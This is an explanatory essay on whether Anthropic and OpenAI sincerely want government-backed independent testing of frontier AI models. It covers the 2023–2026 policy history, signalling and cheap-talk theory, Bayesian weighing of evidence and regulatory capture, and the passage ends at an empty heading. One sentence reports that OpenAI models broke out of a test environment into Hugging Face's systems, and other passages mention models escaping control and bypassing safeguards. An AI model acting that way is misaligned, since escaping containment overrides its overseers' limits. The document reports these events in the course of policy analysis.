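# Are AI companies sincere when they ask governments to have their models independently tested?

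## What AI companies have asked governments to do

Anthropic and OpenAI build and sell some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. Both companies warn that such models could help people make biological weapons, help them attack critical computer systems, or escape human control. In June 2026 both published proposals for a US law that would require outside testing of these models. Companies seldom ask governments to supervise their main product more closely, and a great deal of money depends on these models. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Some observers think the requests are sincere, while others suspect that the companies want to hold off competitors or advertise how powerful their products are.

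### What it means to test a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "most capable", and one option is the amount of computation used in training. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its June proposals, puts the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and adds a condition on the developer's size.

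An evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program and writing code to exploit it. They also check whether the developer's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, hold when a determined user tries to get round them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, an evaluation covers the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains when it is released with those safeguards. A model with alarming abilities may be fairly safe behind good safeguards, so testing its abilities alone does not show how safe it is.

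Cybersecurity risks made independent testing urgent in 2026. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company withheld the model because of that risk.

An audit, unlike a test, checks whether a developer follows stated rules, which may be its own. A company with lax rules could therefore pass an audit and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI's blueprint proposes both audits and tests. An outside firm would audit each large developer once a year for compliance, including with the developer's own safety framework, and a government body would evaluate the most capable models before release. OpenAI also proposes periodic "technical assessments" to cover developments between releases, especially how far AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors,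 which the industry calls recursive self-improvement.

Developers run many of these tests on their own models. In a third-party evaluation, another body does the testing or reviews the developer's assessment of the risks. The best-known evaluator outside government is METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do autonomously. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and accepts computing credits from the companies it works with. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee and can observe a model during training as well as test the finished product. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

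A third-party evaluation is government-backed when a law requires it, or when a state agency performs, licenses or funds it. An agency can do the testing itself, somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Alternatively, the government can authorise private organisations to test models to an official standard, and can inspect those organisations itself, an approach called "regulatory markets". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts either approach in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

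The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Britain has a comparable body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The new element in the 2026 proposals is that testing would be compulsory.

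### From licences to voluntary testing, 2023–2025

The first prominent request came in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate. He supported a licensing scheme for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, but did not think existing models needed licenses. The senators welcomed this. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large corporations coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

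People outside the hearing were more critical, according to The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. Sarah Myers West, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, expected a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would leave companies free of real liability. She also objected that talk of future systems postpones accountability, and the hearing did pass over known harms such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. The heads of two smaller AI companies had nearly the opposite worry. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI said regulation always favours incumbents, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, compared requiring a licence to train models to requiring one to write code.

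Critics therefore called OpenAI's proposal both too weak and too heavy. Both criticisms can be true if a rule costs a large company little and a small one a lot. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, combined them at the hearing when he warned of something like greenwashing that would "just keep out the little players". Altman himself raised the problem of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to control. He said he did not want to slow startups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things". Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist and a critic of the industry, could see a use for licensing individual developers.

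In March 2024 Anthropic published a policy statement arguing that frontier models needed an effective system of third-party testing, but it did not immediately press for mandatory testing. In 2025 it gave priority to transparency, arguing that developers should disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and that lawmakers could write stricter rules once there was more evidence. It supported disclosure laws in California and New York on those grounds. In 2026, after his position had changed, Amodei explained that nobody had known what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real danger. A March 2025 document partly supports his account. In it, Anthropic told the Trump administration that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers should have to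 test their systems for them.

By then OpenAI had moved a long way from supporting licences. In January 2025 it proposed that a federal agency evaluate companies' models and that the companies get preemption in return, meaning that federal AI laws would displace state ones. Sherry pointed out in *OpenAI Details How It Would Like AI to Be Regulated* that no model would have needed to be evaluated before going on sale. Two months later, OpenAI's submission to the administration repeatedly stressed that cooperation should be voluntary. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* compared the companies' submissions and judged OpenAI's the weakest, below even Google's.

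This was a reversal in tone, but less clearly one in substance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the biggest risk of AI might be missing out on the opportunity. But Altman had also exempted the models of the day in 2023. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, another statement from before the change of 2026, likewise says that AI at roughly its present level should carry minimal extra regulation and treats superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a separate case. A company that holds this view can oppose every rule now proposed and still say that it favours regulation. Outsiders can tell whether it would accept regulation of more powerful systems only once it concedes that those systems have arrived.

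### The proposals of 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber capabilities of advanced AI before Congress acted. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026, though some accounts say he signed it on June 1. It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests, which the director of the National Security Agency will use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

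The order's wording is permissive ("may"), and one clause rules out reading it as authority for any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. An earlier draft had a voluntary window of up to 90 days. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, published by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reports that industry representatives objected to the window because it would slow product releases. It does not name the companies involved, so the episode is not evidence against any particular one.

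OpenAI's blueprint is also dated June 2, though the company released it the next day in a post titled *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). In it OpenAI asked for compulsory evaluation by CAISI before the most capable models go public, which it had declined to ask for fifteen months earlier, but it did not ask that CAISI be able to stop a release. Anthropic followed on June 10 with its Advanced AI Framework and Amodei's essay, and went further by asking that government be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that third-party assessment shows to be too dangerous. Amodei wrote that transparency had been right for its time, but that Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were no longer hypothetical.

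OpenAI's position was less settled than the blueprint suggests. In July, after its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, Altman said on a podcast that the pace of AI development might have to slow. He thought the difficulty was finding a mechanism that would not shut out competitors or look like collusion among the leading laboratories. Inc. Russia, summarising a TechCrunch report, added that OpenAI still opposed direct state regulation of models and wanted independent industry organisations to do the checking. That appears to conflict with a compulsory government evaluation. The blueprint gives private assessors a large role alongside CAISI, which may explain some of the difference, and Inc. Russia's summary may have omitted a qualification.

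On September 12, Amodei (2026) went beyond testing finished models and called for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. The first was to have embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and asked governments to require it of its rivals. The second was to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries. The third was to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments.

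Altman publicly agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, said he was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", and thought companies should begin without waiting for a law. Trump rejected the call to slow down, but the White House obtained a voluntary accord with leading AI companies later that month, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated steps similar to his own.

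In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI systems that build their successors, and slower frontier AI development in general. According to UA.News, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would do the testing, and a regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

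A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a new threshold of capability. It is less clear to whom they would have to show this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from Greece, notes that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

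OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. It has begun to publish its own scores, but these come from the company's internal code, InfoCom reports, and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. As it stands, the November proposal includes less independent testing than the June blueprint. Both companies also cited delays they had imposed on their own work that day as proof of good faith.

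### Where the other companies stand

The two companies making these requests disagree openly, so they do not look much like a cartel with an agreed programme. In October Altman told Politico that a basic difference over regulation still separated OpenAI from Anthropic. According to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026), a Hungarian report of the interview, he called it a completely unacceptable bargain for one San Francisco laboratory to hold the technology and hand out its benefits in order to avoid the risks. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept this as a description of its policy.

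In its March 2025 submission, Google asked for milder measures: voluntary technical evaluations, industry standards and federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk. It also suggested that each developer's home government do the testing, so that a model that passed in one country would not have to be retested in others. The publication Transformer found it unclear what Google thought the national framework should contain.

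Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" after Amodei's September essay. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, also backed the call, according to headlines in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Both companies have agreements with CAISI, but a post supporting pacing is a much smaller step than proposing a law with penalties. Meta's position is less clear. Hatheway does not list it among the companies with CAISI testing agreements in May 2026, but some of its employees were among the 1,178 people at AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for government support in developing ways to slow AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the appeal as companies.

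### The accusers and the defenders

The people who distrust the requests have little else in common. They include academic critics such as Marcus, research groups such as AI Now that want tougher rules than the companies propose, and founders such as Mostaque and Delangue who fear having to comply with new rules. Altman partly shares their distrust. He said in July that some participants in the debate may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies. Amodei is the most prominent defender, and he acknowledges that his advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Defenders outside the companies include Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that is often harsh about OpenAI but dismissed the capture theory as "always absurd". Trump is in neither group. He opposes new restrictions because he thinks they would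 help China, whatever the companies' motives for requesting them.

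## What it means for a company to be sincere, and what counts as evidence

People who argue about whether AI companies are sincere often mean different things by "sincere." Calling Anthropic sincere can mean that its leaders believe AI is dangerous, that the company really wants Congress to pass a testing law, or that it would still want the law if the law cost it money. Good evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

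### Belief, support and willingness to pay

A company can believe a danger is real without wanting a rule against it. If Amodei is right that Anthropic supported disclosure laws first because nobody yet knew what to test for, the company feared the danger for about two years before it wanted mandatory testing.

A company can also want a rule without believing in the danger. If it wants Congress to preempt state AI laws and expects to be asked for something in return, it might offer its models for testing even if it thought them harmless. OpenAI proposed a trade of this kind in January 2025. It may well have believed in the danger at the time, but a company that didn't could have made the same offer.

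A company may also want a rule only if it isn't too burdensome. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying cut the voluntary testing period in Trump's June order from 90 days to 30. A developer could sincerely favour a 30-day test and oppose a 90-day one, since each extra month delays sales.

Willingness to pay is a matter of degree, since no company would support every rule at any price. It also depends on what rivals pay. A rule that costs one company $10 million and its competitor $100 million may be a good deal for the first, which is one reason people worry about regulatory capture.

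### Belief and profit can go together

Much of the public argument assumes that a company is either sincere or commercial. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a stark version of this argument in *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026). If the companies truly believe their products could cause widespread harm, he argues, their only moral option is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He compares Anthropic to an imaginary Ford that publishes a slick report on the chance that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, then says it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

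Newport condemns the companies whether or not they are lying. Many people go further and treat the companies' continued building of AI as proof that their fear is fake. That inference holds only if people stop doing work they think is dangerous. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, rejects that premise from experience. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company is acting responsibly.

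A company that believes in the danger might still keep building if it expects its rivals to build the technology anyway. If it stopped alone, it would lose revenue and influence and might barely reduce the danger. A rule that bound everyone would reduce the danger more and put the company at less of a disadvantage, so it would build, warn and ask for regulation all at once. The comparison with Ford fails here, because Ford could end the fires in its own trucks by not making them. But a company that simply wants to keep building could give the same explanation, which depends on the claim that stopping alone would achieve little, and any developer has an incentive to accept that claim.

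In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called it "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns are decades older than Anthropic or OpenAI. He thinks the chief executives are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, though most of them don't think that is possible. He also said they may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The age of the concern is good evidence that the companies did not invent it, but weaker evidence of what any one executive thinks today.

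The companies also have a commercial interest. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, observes that both companies sharpened their warnings as they prepared to list on the stock market. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* sets the warnings beside new models, free usage promotions and filings for stock listings. All of this would look the same whether or not the executives believed what they were saying. An executive may or may not believe a claim, and the claim may or may not serve the company's interest, so there are four possible combinations.

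| | The rule serves the company's interest | The rule harms the company's interest |
|---|---|---|
| The company believes in the danger | It asks for the rule and prefers the version that suits it. It also takes precautions that nobody has demanded. If the terms turn against it, its support weakens but survives. | It asks for the rule over investors' objections and accepts losses. Rivals gain on it, so the pressure to soften its position grows. |
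| The company does not believe in the danger | It asks for the rule while the rule pays. It favours terms that weigh more on rivals, takes few precautions out of sight, and drops its support when the costs rise. | It stays silent or opposes the rule. It may also praise the rule in public and lobby against it in private. |

When a rule serves a company's interest, the company will say much the same things in public whether or not it believes in the danger. But that interest can change. An amendment can make a profitable bill expensive, and a voluntary promise that had no effect on the company's business last year can delay a product this year. What the company does then is much better evidence of its sincerity than what it said while the rule served its interest.

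### Whose beliefs count

A company's chief executive, researchers, lobbyists, directors and investors may all think differently. The most direct evidence concerns the researchers. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two current Anthropic employees back Coxon's claim about belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, writes that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Coxon says that many executives tone down their language for the press and express fear privately.

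These statements are hard to explain as marketing, because Coxon attacks both companies in the same post and Hubinger admits that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) places them in a longer series that includes Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, Ilya Sutskever resigning from OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety, and the employees' appeal of July 2026. It seems very likely that much of the technical staff believes in the danger. Their belief doesn't establish that the danger is real, because companies that talk about catastrophe attract people who already worry about it.

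Staff opinion is a poor guide to what a company will do. Sutskever left OpenAI even though he was its chief scientist and a co-founder. A lobbyist's private opinion hardly matters, since lobbyists are paid to argue for what the client wants. Investors may have bought shares only for the return, and The Next Web expects a stock listing to pressure the companies to grow even faster. A chief executive can be sincere and still lose an argument with the board, or leave.

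List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that a company can have beliefs, because groups such as companies are agents over and above the people who compose them. This is easier to accept when a company's position differs from that of most of its directors. Suppose three directors vote on whether their company's models are dangerous and on whether a proposed law would reduce the danger, and the company will back the law if both answers are yes. Ada votes yes on both. Ben thinks the models are dangerous but the law is useless, and Cara thinks the law would work but the models are harmless. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the company backs the law, although only Ada would have done so on her own.

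Other philosophers reply that individuals did everything in this story, and that "the company believes" is at most a useful fiction. We can ask what Anthropic or OpenAI believes without settling this dispute, as long as we are clear about what we mean. "The company believes AI is dangerous" might mean that most of its people think so, that they think so and know this about one another, or that the company has adopted the view through its own procedures and acts on it. The researchers' posts support the claim about people. The claim about procedures is more useful to the public, because a company's commitments have to outlast the employees who wrote them.

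An official position is not enough to establish belief, though. On Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a case in which every director of Philip Morris believes that smoking is addictive and harmful, but they jointly adopt the official position that it is neither because of the money at stake. If a group believed whatever its members jointly accepted, Philip Morris would believe that smoking is neither addictive nor harmful. Lackey objects that such a theory leaves no way to distinguish a group that states its belief from a group that lies. According to Dunn's review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups*, Lackey holds that lying requires at least stating something while believing that it is false.

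Lackey's example suggests testing sincerity by comparing what a company's leaders say privately with what the company says publicly. Philip Morris's directors were more worried in private than in public, and Coxon reports a much smaller gap in the same direction at the AI companies. The accusation of hype requires the opposite, that executives are less worried in private than in public. Internal messages in which executives laughed at their own warnings would therefore be strong evidence for it.

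Sincere people can also deceive themselves. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) describes a businesswoman whose firm shows signs of failing. At some level she is aware of information that should lead her to see this, but her wishes lead her to believe the opposite, and she takes out a loan, convinced that things are picking up. She is not lying to the bank, but the bank would be unwise to rely on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts accounts of self-deception by whether they treat the standard cases as intentional, and *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025) reviews how psychologists have studied motivated false beliefs in experiments. Whether self-deception is intentional affects how much to blame the businesswoman, but the bank's loan is at risk either way.

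The belief that "my product might kill people" is not obviously comfortable for an AI executive, although it does make the work seem important. It is much more convenient to believe that a careful company has to stay at the frontier, or that the right threshold for regulation lies just where the company can comply and its rivals would struggle. An executive might hold both of these beliefs honestly, and both might be true, but the executive's sincerity would be little evidence for them. Altman allowed for this kind of unknowing self-interest in his July remark about arguments for concentrating control of AI.

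### When motives matter

A company's motives for proposing a law don't determine whether the law is good. Some people judge a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it, and philosophers call this the genetic fallacy. A seat-belt manufacturer that lobbies for a seat-belt law stands to make money, but whether belts save lives depends on what happens in crashes. Similarly, whether compulsory testing would protect people from dangerous models depends on the tests, the competence of the testers and what happens after a model fails.

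The same standard applies to people who accuse companies of insincerity. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Altman described Amodei's warnings as "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competing company and had something to gain from the accusation, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

A company's motives become relevant when the public cannot check its reasons. Developers see their models long before anyone else does. Axios argues that it would therefore be reckless to dismiss insiders' warnings, but concedes that outsiders cannot verify warnings this vague. If a company tells senators what an unreleased model can do, the senators have to decide whether to believe it, and the company's interests are relevant to that decision.

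Motive also matters when a company helps to write a bill, because the company can put an advantage for itself into a definition or threshold that few legislators will understand. It makes sense to read such a draft more suspiciously. But once an independent expert has worked out what a clause would do, knowing the company's motive adds very little.

Finally, motive matters when a policy depends on what the company does later. Agencies usually fill in the details of a law after it passes, and companies lobby over those details when the public has stopped watching. Voluntary schemes depend even more on goodwill. Under the June order, for example, developers can stop giving early access whenever they want.

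A company's sincerity is less important under a strong testing law. If a competent agency examines the model itself and can block its release, the public needs to trust the developer less. Sincerity matters most under the weakest proposals, which let the developer do its own testing, choose its assessor or decide what to publish.

### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. A speech in favour of regulation is usually cheap talk, but it may still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant called Sally. In one version, Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she had high ability, and the employer wants to give her that job only if she does. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and she wants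 it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability in any case, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. It shows that the sender will reveal only a range that contains the truth, and that communication can be more informative when their interests are closer.

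An invented example shows why a rough statement can be believable when a precise one isn't. Suppose a model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and legislators want a law exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company knows the danger and wants a law 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict laws hurt its rivals more. Legislators can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But suppose they take "low" to mean a danger below 0.3 and "high" to mean one above it, and set the law's strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company whose model has a danger of 0.2 wants a strictness of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, it truthfully says "low". If the company wants a law stricter than legislators do by 0.25 or more, legislators can learn nothing about the danger from what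 it says.

The legislators in this example know how far the company's wishes differ from theirs, and in which direction. Real legislators may not, and if they don't know the direction, they can't correct for bias in what a company tells them. Critics who suspect hype think the companies overstate the danger, while Coxon thinks executives understate it.

People normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Another response is to ignore everything the companies say. Farrell and Rabin note that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rational behaviour, but they find this absurd where speaker and listener share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie.

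That question is harder to answer when a company speaks to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* shows that a second audience can either keep a speaker honest or make the speaker less credible to the first. If a warning about catastrophe frightens investors, it costs the company money, which gives legislators more reason to believe it. But the company profits from the warning if investors take it as a sign that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

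Companies can also lie more easily in some statements than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in how economists model communication. In the first, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say, while in the second they can lie freely. Test results that an outsider can reproduce are close to the first extreme, and an executive's account of an unreleased model is close to the second. Independent testing would make more of what companies claim easier to verify.

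### When actions are informative

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the quality it is meant to show. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers employers who cannot see how productive applicants are. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and education makes no one more productive.

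Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker would keep 0.5 after paying for the education, so they skip it and take 1. A more productive worker, for whom education costs less, would keep 1.25, so they get educated. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

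An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one, after counting what each gets in return. If delaying a product costs any developer $100 million in sales, a company that expects the product to cause a disaster believes it has avoided one in return, while a company with no such fear gets nothing unless the delay brings good publicity. The delay is also weaker evidence if one company is much richer than another, since it may show little more than that the company can afford it.

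CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a slightly different definition, under which the sender pays a price for backing down from a promise or threat. It distinguishes four kinds of cost, which developers can incur in different ways:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to have models tested, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for instance by building testing facilities.
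- Instalment costs come later and keep coming, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs are paid up front but may be recovered. A model that is easier to interpret costs money to build and may also be a better product.

The same act can fall under several headings. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and gave selected technology partners access. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that no regulator forced Anthropic to withhold it. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, but it may have made up for some of that loss through its relations with those partners and its reputation.

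A company can also make it hard for itself to change its mind. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper about relations between states, defines a credible commitment as one that a state's adversaries believe it will keep. It separates costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", acts that make breaking the commitment difficult or impossible. A binding law constrains a developer much more than its own safety policy does, because the developer can rewrite the policy. But a company risks almost nothing by asking for such a law if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

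### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of evidence of different strength. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the company is sincere ÷ probability of the evidence if it is strategic)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a sincere company and a strategic one are equally likely to produce a piece of evidence, the ratio is 1, and the evidence doesn't change how likely it is that the company is sincere.

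The figures below are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real company. A "sincere" company would support the rule even if doing so significantly hurt the company, while a "strategic" one supports it only as long as it benefits from doing so. An observer starts out thinking the company is equally likely to be either, then learns, in order, that it has called for regulation, done something that hurt its own interests, and broken a promise.

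| What the observer learns | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio | New odds that the company is sincere | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| It calls for regulation | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| It takes a costly action | 50% | 10% | 5 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| It breaks a promise | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

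The call for regulation barely changes the observer's view, because most strategic companies would make it too. The costly action is much stronger evidence of sincerity, even though half of sincere companies would not take it. The broken promise is strong but not conclusive evidence against sincerity, since sincere companies also break promises when circumstances change or investors insist.

If the company had not taken the costly action, that would also have been evidence. A sincere company fails to act in 50% of cases and a strategic one in 90%, a ratio of about 0.56, so the odds that the company is sincere would have fallen from 1.5:1 to about 0.83:1. The drop is modest because reassuring others is costly for sincere companies too.

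Two observers can agree on what each piece of evidence means and still disagree about whether the company is sincere, because they started with different estimates. The three pieces of evidence together multiply the odds of sincerity by 2.5. An observer who began at odds of 1 to 4 (20%) would finish at about 38%, and one who began at 4 to 1 (80%) would finish at about 91%.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

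The example allows only two kinds of company, but a real company can believe in the danger and also profit from the rule, or believe in the danger because the belief is convenient. Accounting for these cases would require dividing the final 71% among more possibilities and estimating how each kind of company behaves.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each event is independent evidence. Ten speeches in favour of regulation, counted at 1.5 each, would raise even odds to about 58 to 1. That is plainly too high, because a company that has given the first speech will probably give the others whether or not it is sincere. Costly actions and broken promises can be connected too. If a company delays a product to soften the reaction to a promise it is about to break, the delay deserves much less credit than it would on its own.

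Companies also choose much of what outsiders see. Suppose a sincere company does something costly at 50% of its opportunities and a strategic company at 10%, and each publicises only the times it does. After five opportunities, the sincere company has a 97% chance of having at least one such story, and the strategic company has a 41% chance. An observer who hears one story and doesn't know about the other opportunities should therefore assume that a sincere company was about 2.4 times as likely as a strategic one to produce it, instead of 5 times. Outsiders may also be seeing less than before. Axios cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford measure of how much developers disclose.

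This is a reason to look beyond announcements. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how AI developers show good intentions, contrasts "artificial" signals, such as agreeing to an audit, with "natural" ones that arise from an organisation's ordinary work. How a company staffs its safety teams, or how it treats an evaluator who reports problems, may be harder to fake than a pledge, but it is also harder for outsiders to observe and interpret.

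Finally, a company may accept a cost as an investment in its reputation. Spence deliberately limited his model to people who enter a market too rarely for building a reputation to be worthwhile, but AI companies deal with the same customers, officials and recruits year after year. A strategic company might therefore give up revenue now to gain more influence over a law later. If 30% of strategic companies would take the costly action, instead of 10%, its likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, and the final probability of sincerity in the example is 45% instead of 71%.

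A company's reputation for being careful still has some value to the public. A company that has spent heavily on that reputation has a reason to be careful, even if nobody there believes in the danger, because it would lose the investment if outsiders caught it being careless. That reason lasts as long as the reputation is worth more to the company than what it could gain by being careless.

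## The argument that testing rules would protect the largest companies

Critics who doubt the companies' motives usually start with competition. A testing law costs money to obey, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay more easily than a start-up can. If the law thins out the competition, the companies that asked for it come out ahead. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Testing rules impose costs that are largely fixed, meaning that they don't shrink much when the company is small.
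2. Fixed costs weigh less on large companies than on small ones.
3. The companies asking for testing rules are large.
4. They know that the rules would weigh less on them than on smaller rivals.
5. Therefore the advantage they expect explains why they ask.

The fifth step could be false even if the first four are true, because a company can profit from a rule and also believe in it. The argument also depends on small companies having to pay the cost of complying, and lawmakers can exempt them.

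### The economic theory

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries demand regulation and politicians supply it. Governments can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes or prop up prices, and the industry can offer votes and money in return. A few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so Stigler expected regulation generally to serve the industry. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

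The theory fits AI less well than it fits airlines. Anthropic and OpenAI face opponents who are also few, rich and well organised, including venture capitalists and other large technology companies. Stigler's reasoning does not clearly predict who wins such a contest.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a firm might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit the leading firm sells and $3 to each unit its rivals sell. If the market price then rises by $2, the leader earns $1 more per unit. If the price rises by only 50 cents, the leader earns 50 cents less. The strategy can work without bankrupting rivals, but the price has to rise by more than the leader's costs do.

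Safety tests don't fit this example well, because a developer tests a model once and then sells it to millions of people. The test adds nothing to the cost of answering one more customer's question, so it gives companies already in the market little reason to raise prices. It could still help them by discouraging new companies from entering, so the capture argument about AI testing is mainly about entry.

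Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how a selfish group and a principled one can want the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the legal shops were shut. Politicians could quote the Baptists while pleasing both groups. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he described the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted regulatory barriers.

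The Baptists in Yandle's story could still have been right about alcohol. Their view of enforcement might distinguish them from the bootleggers, since Baptists would also have wanted the police to arrest bootleggers. In AI, though, the sincere and the self-interested supporters of testing rules may work for the same company, or be the same person.

### Who makes the accusation

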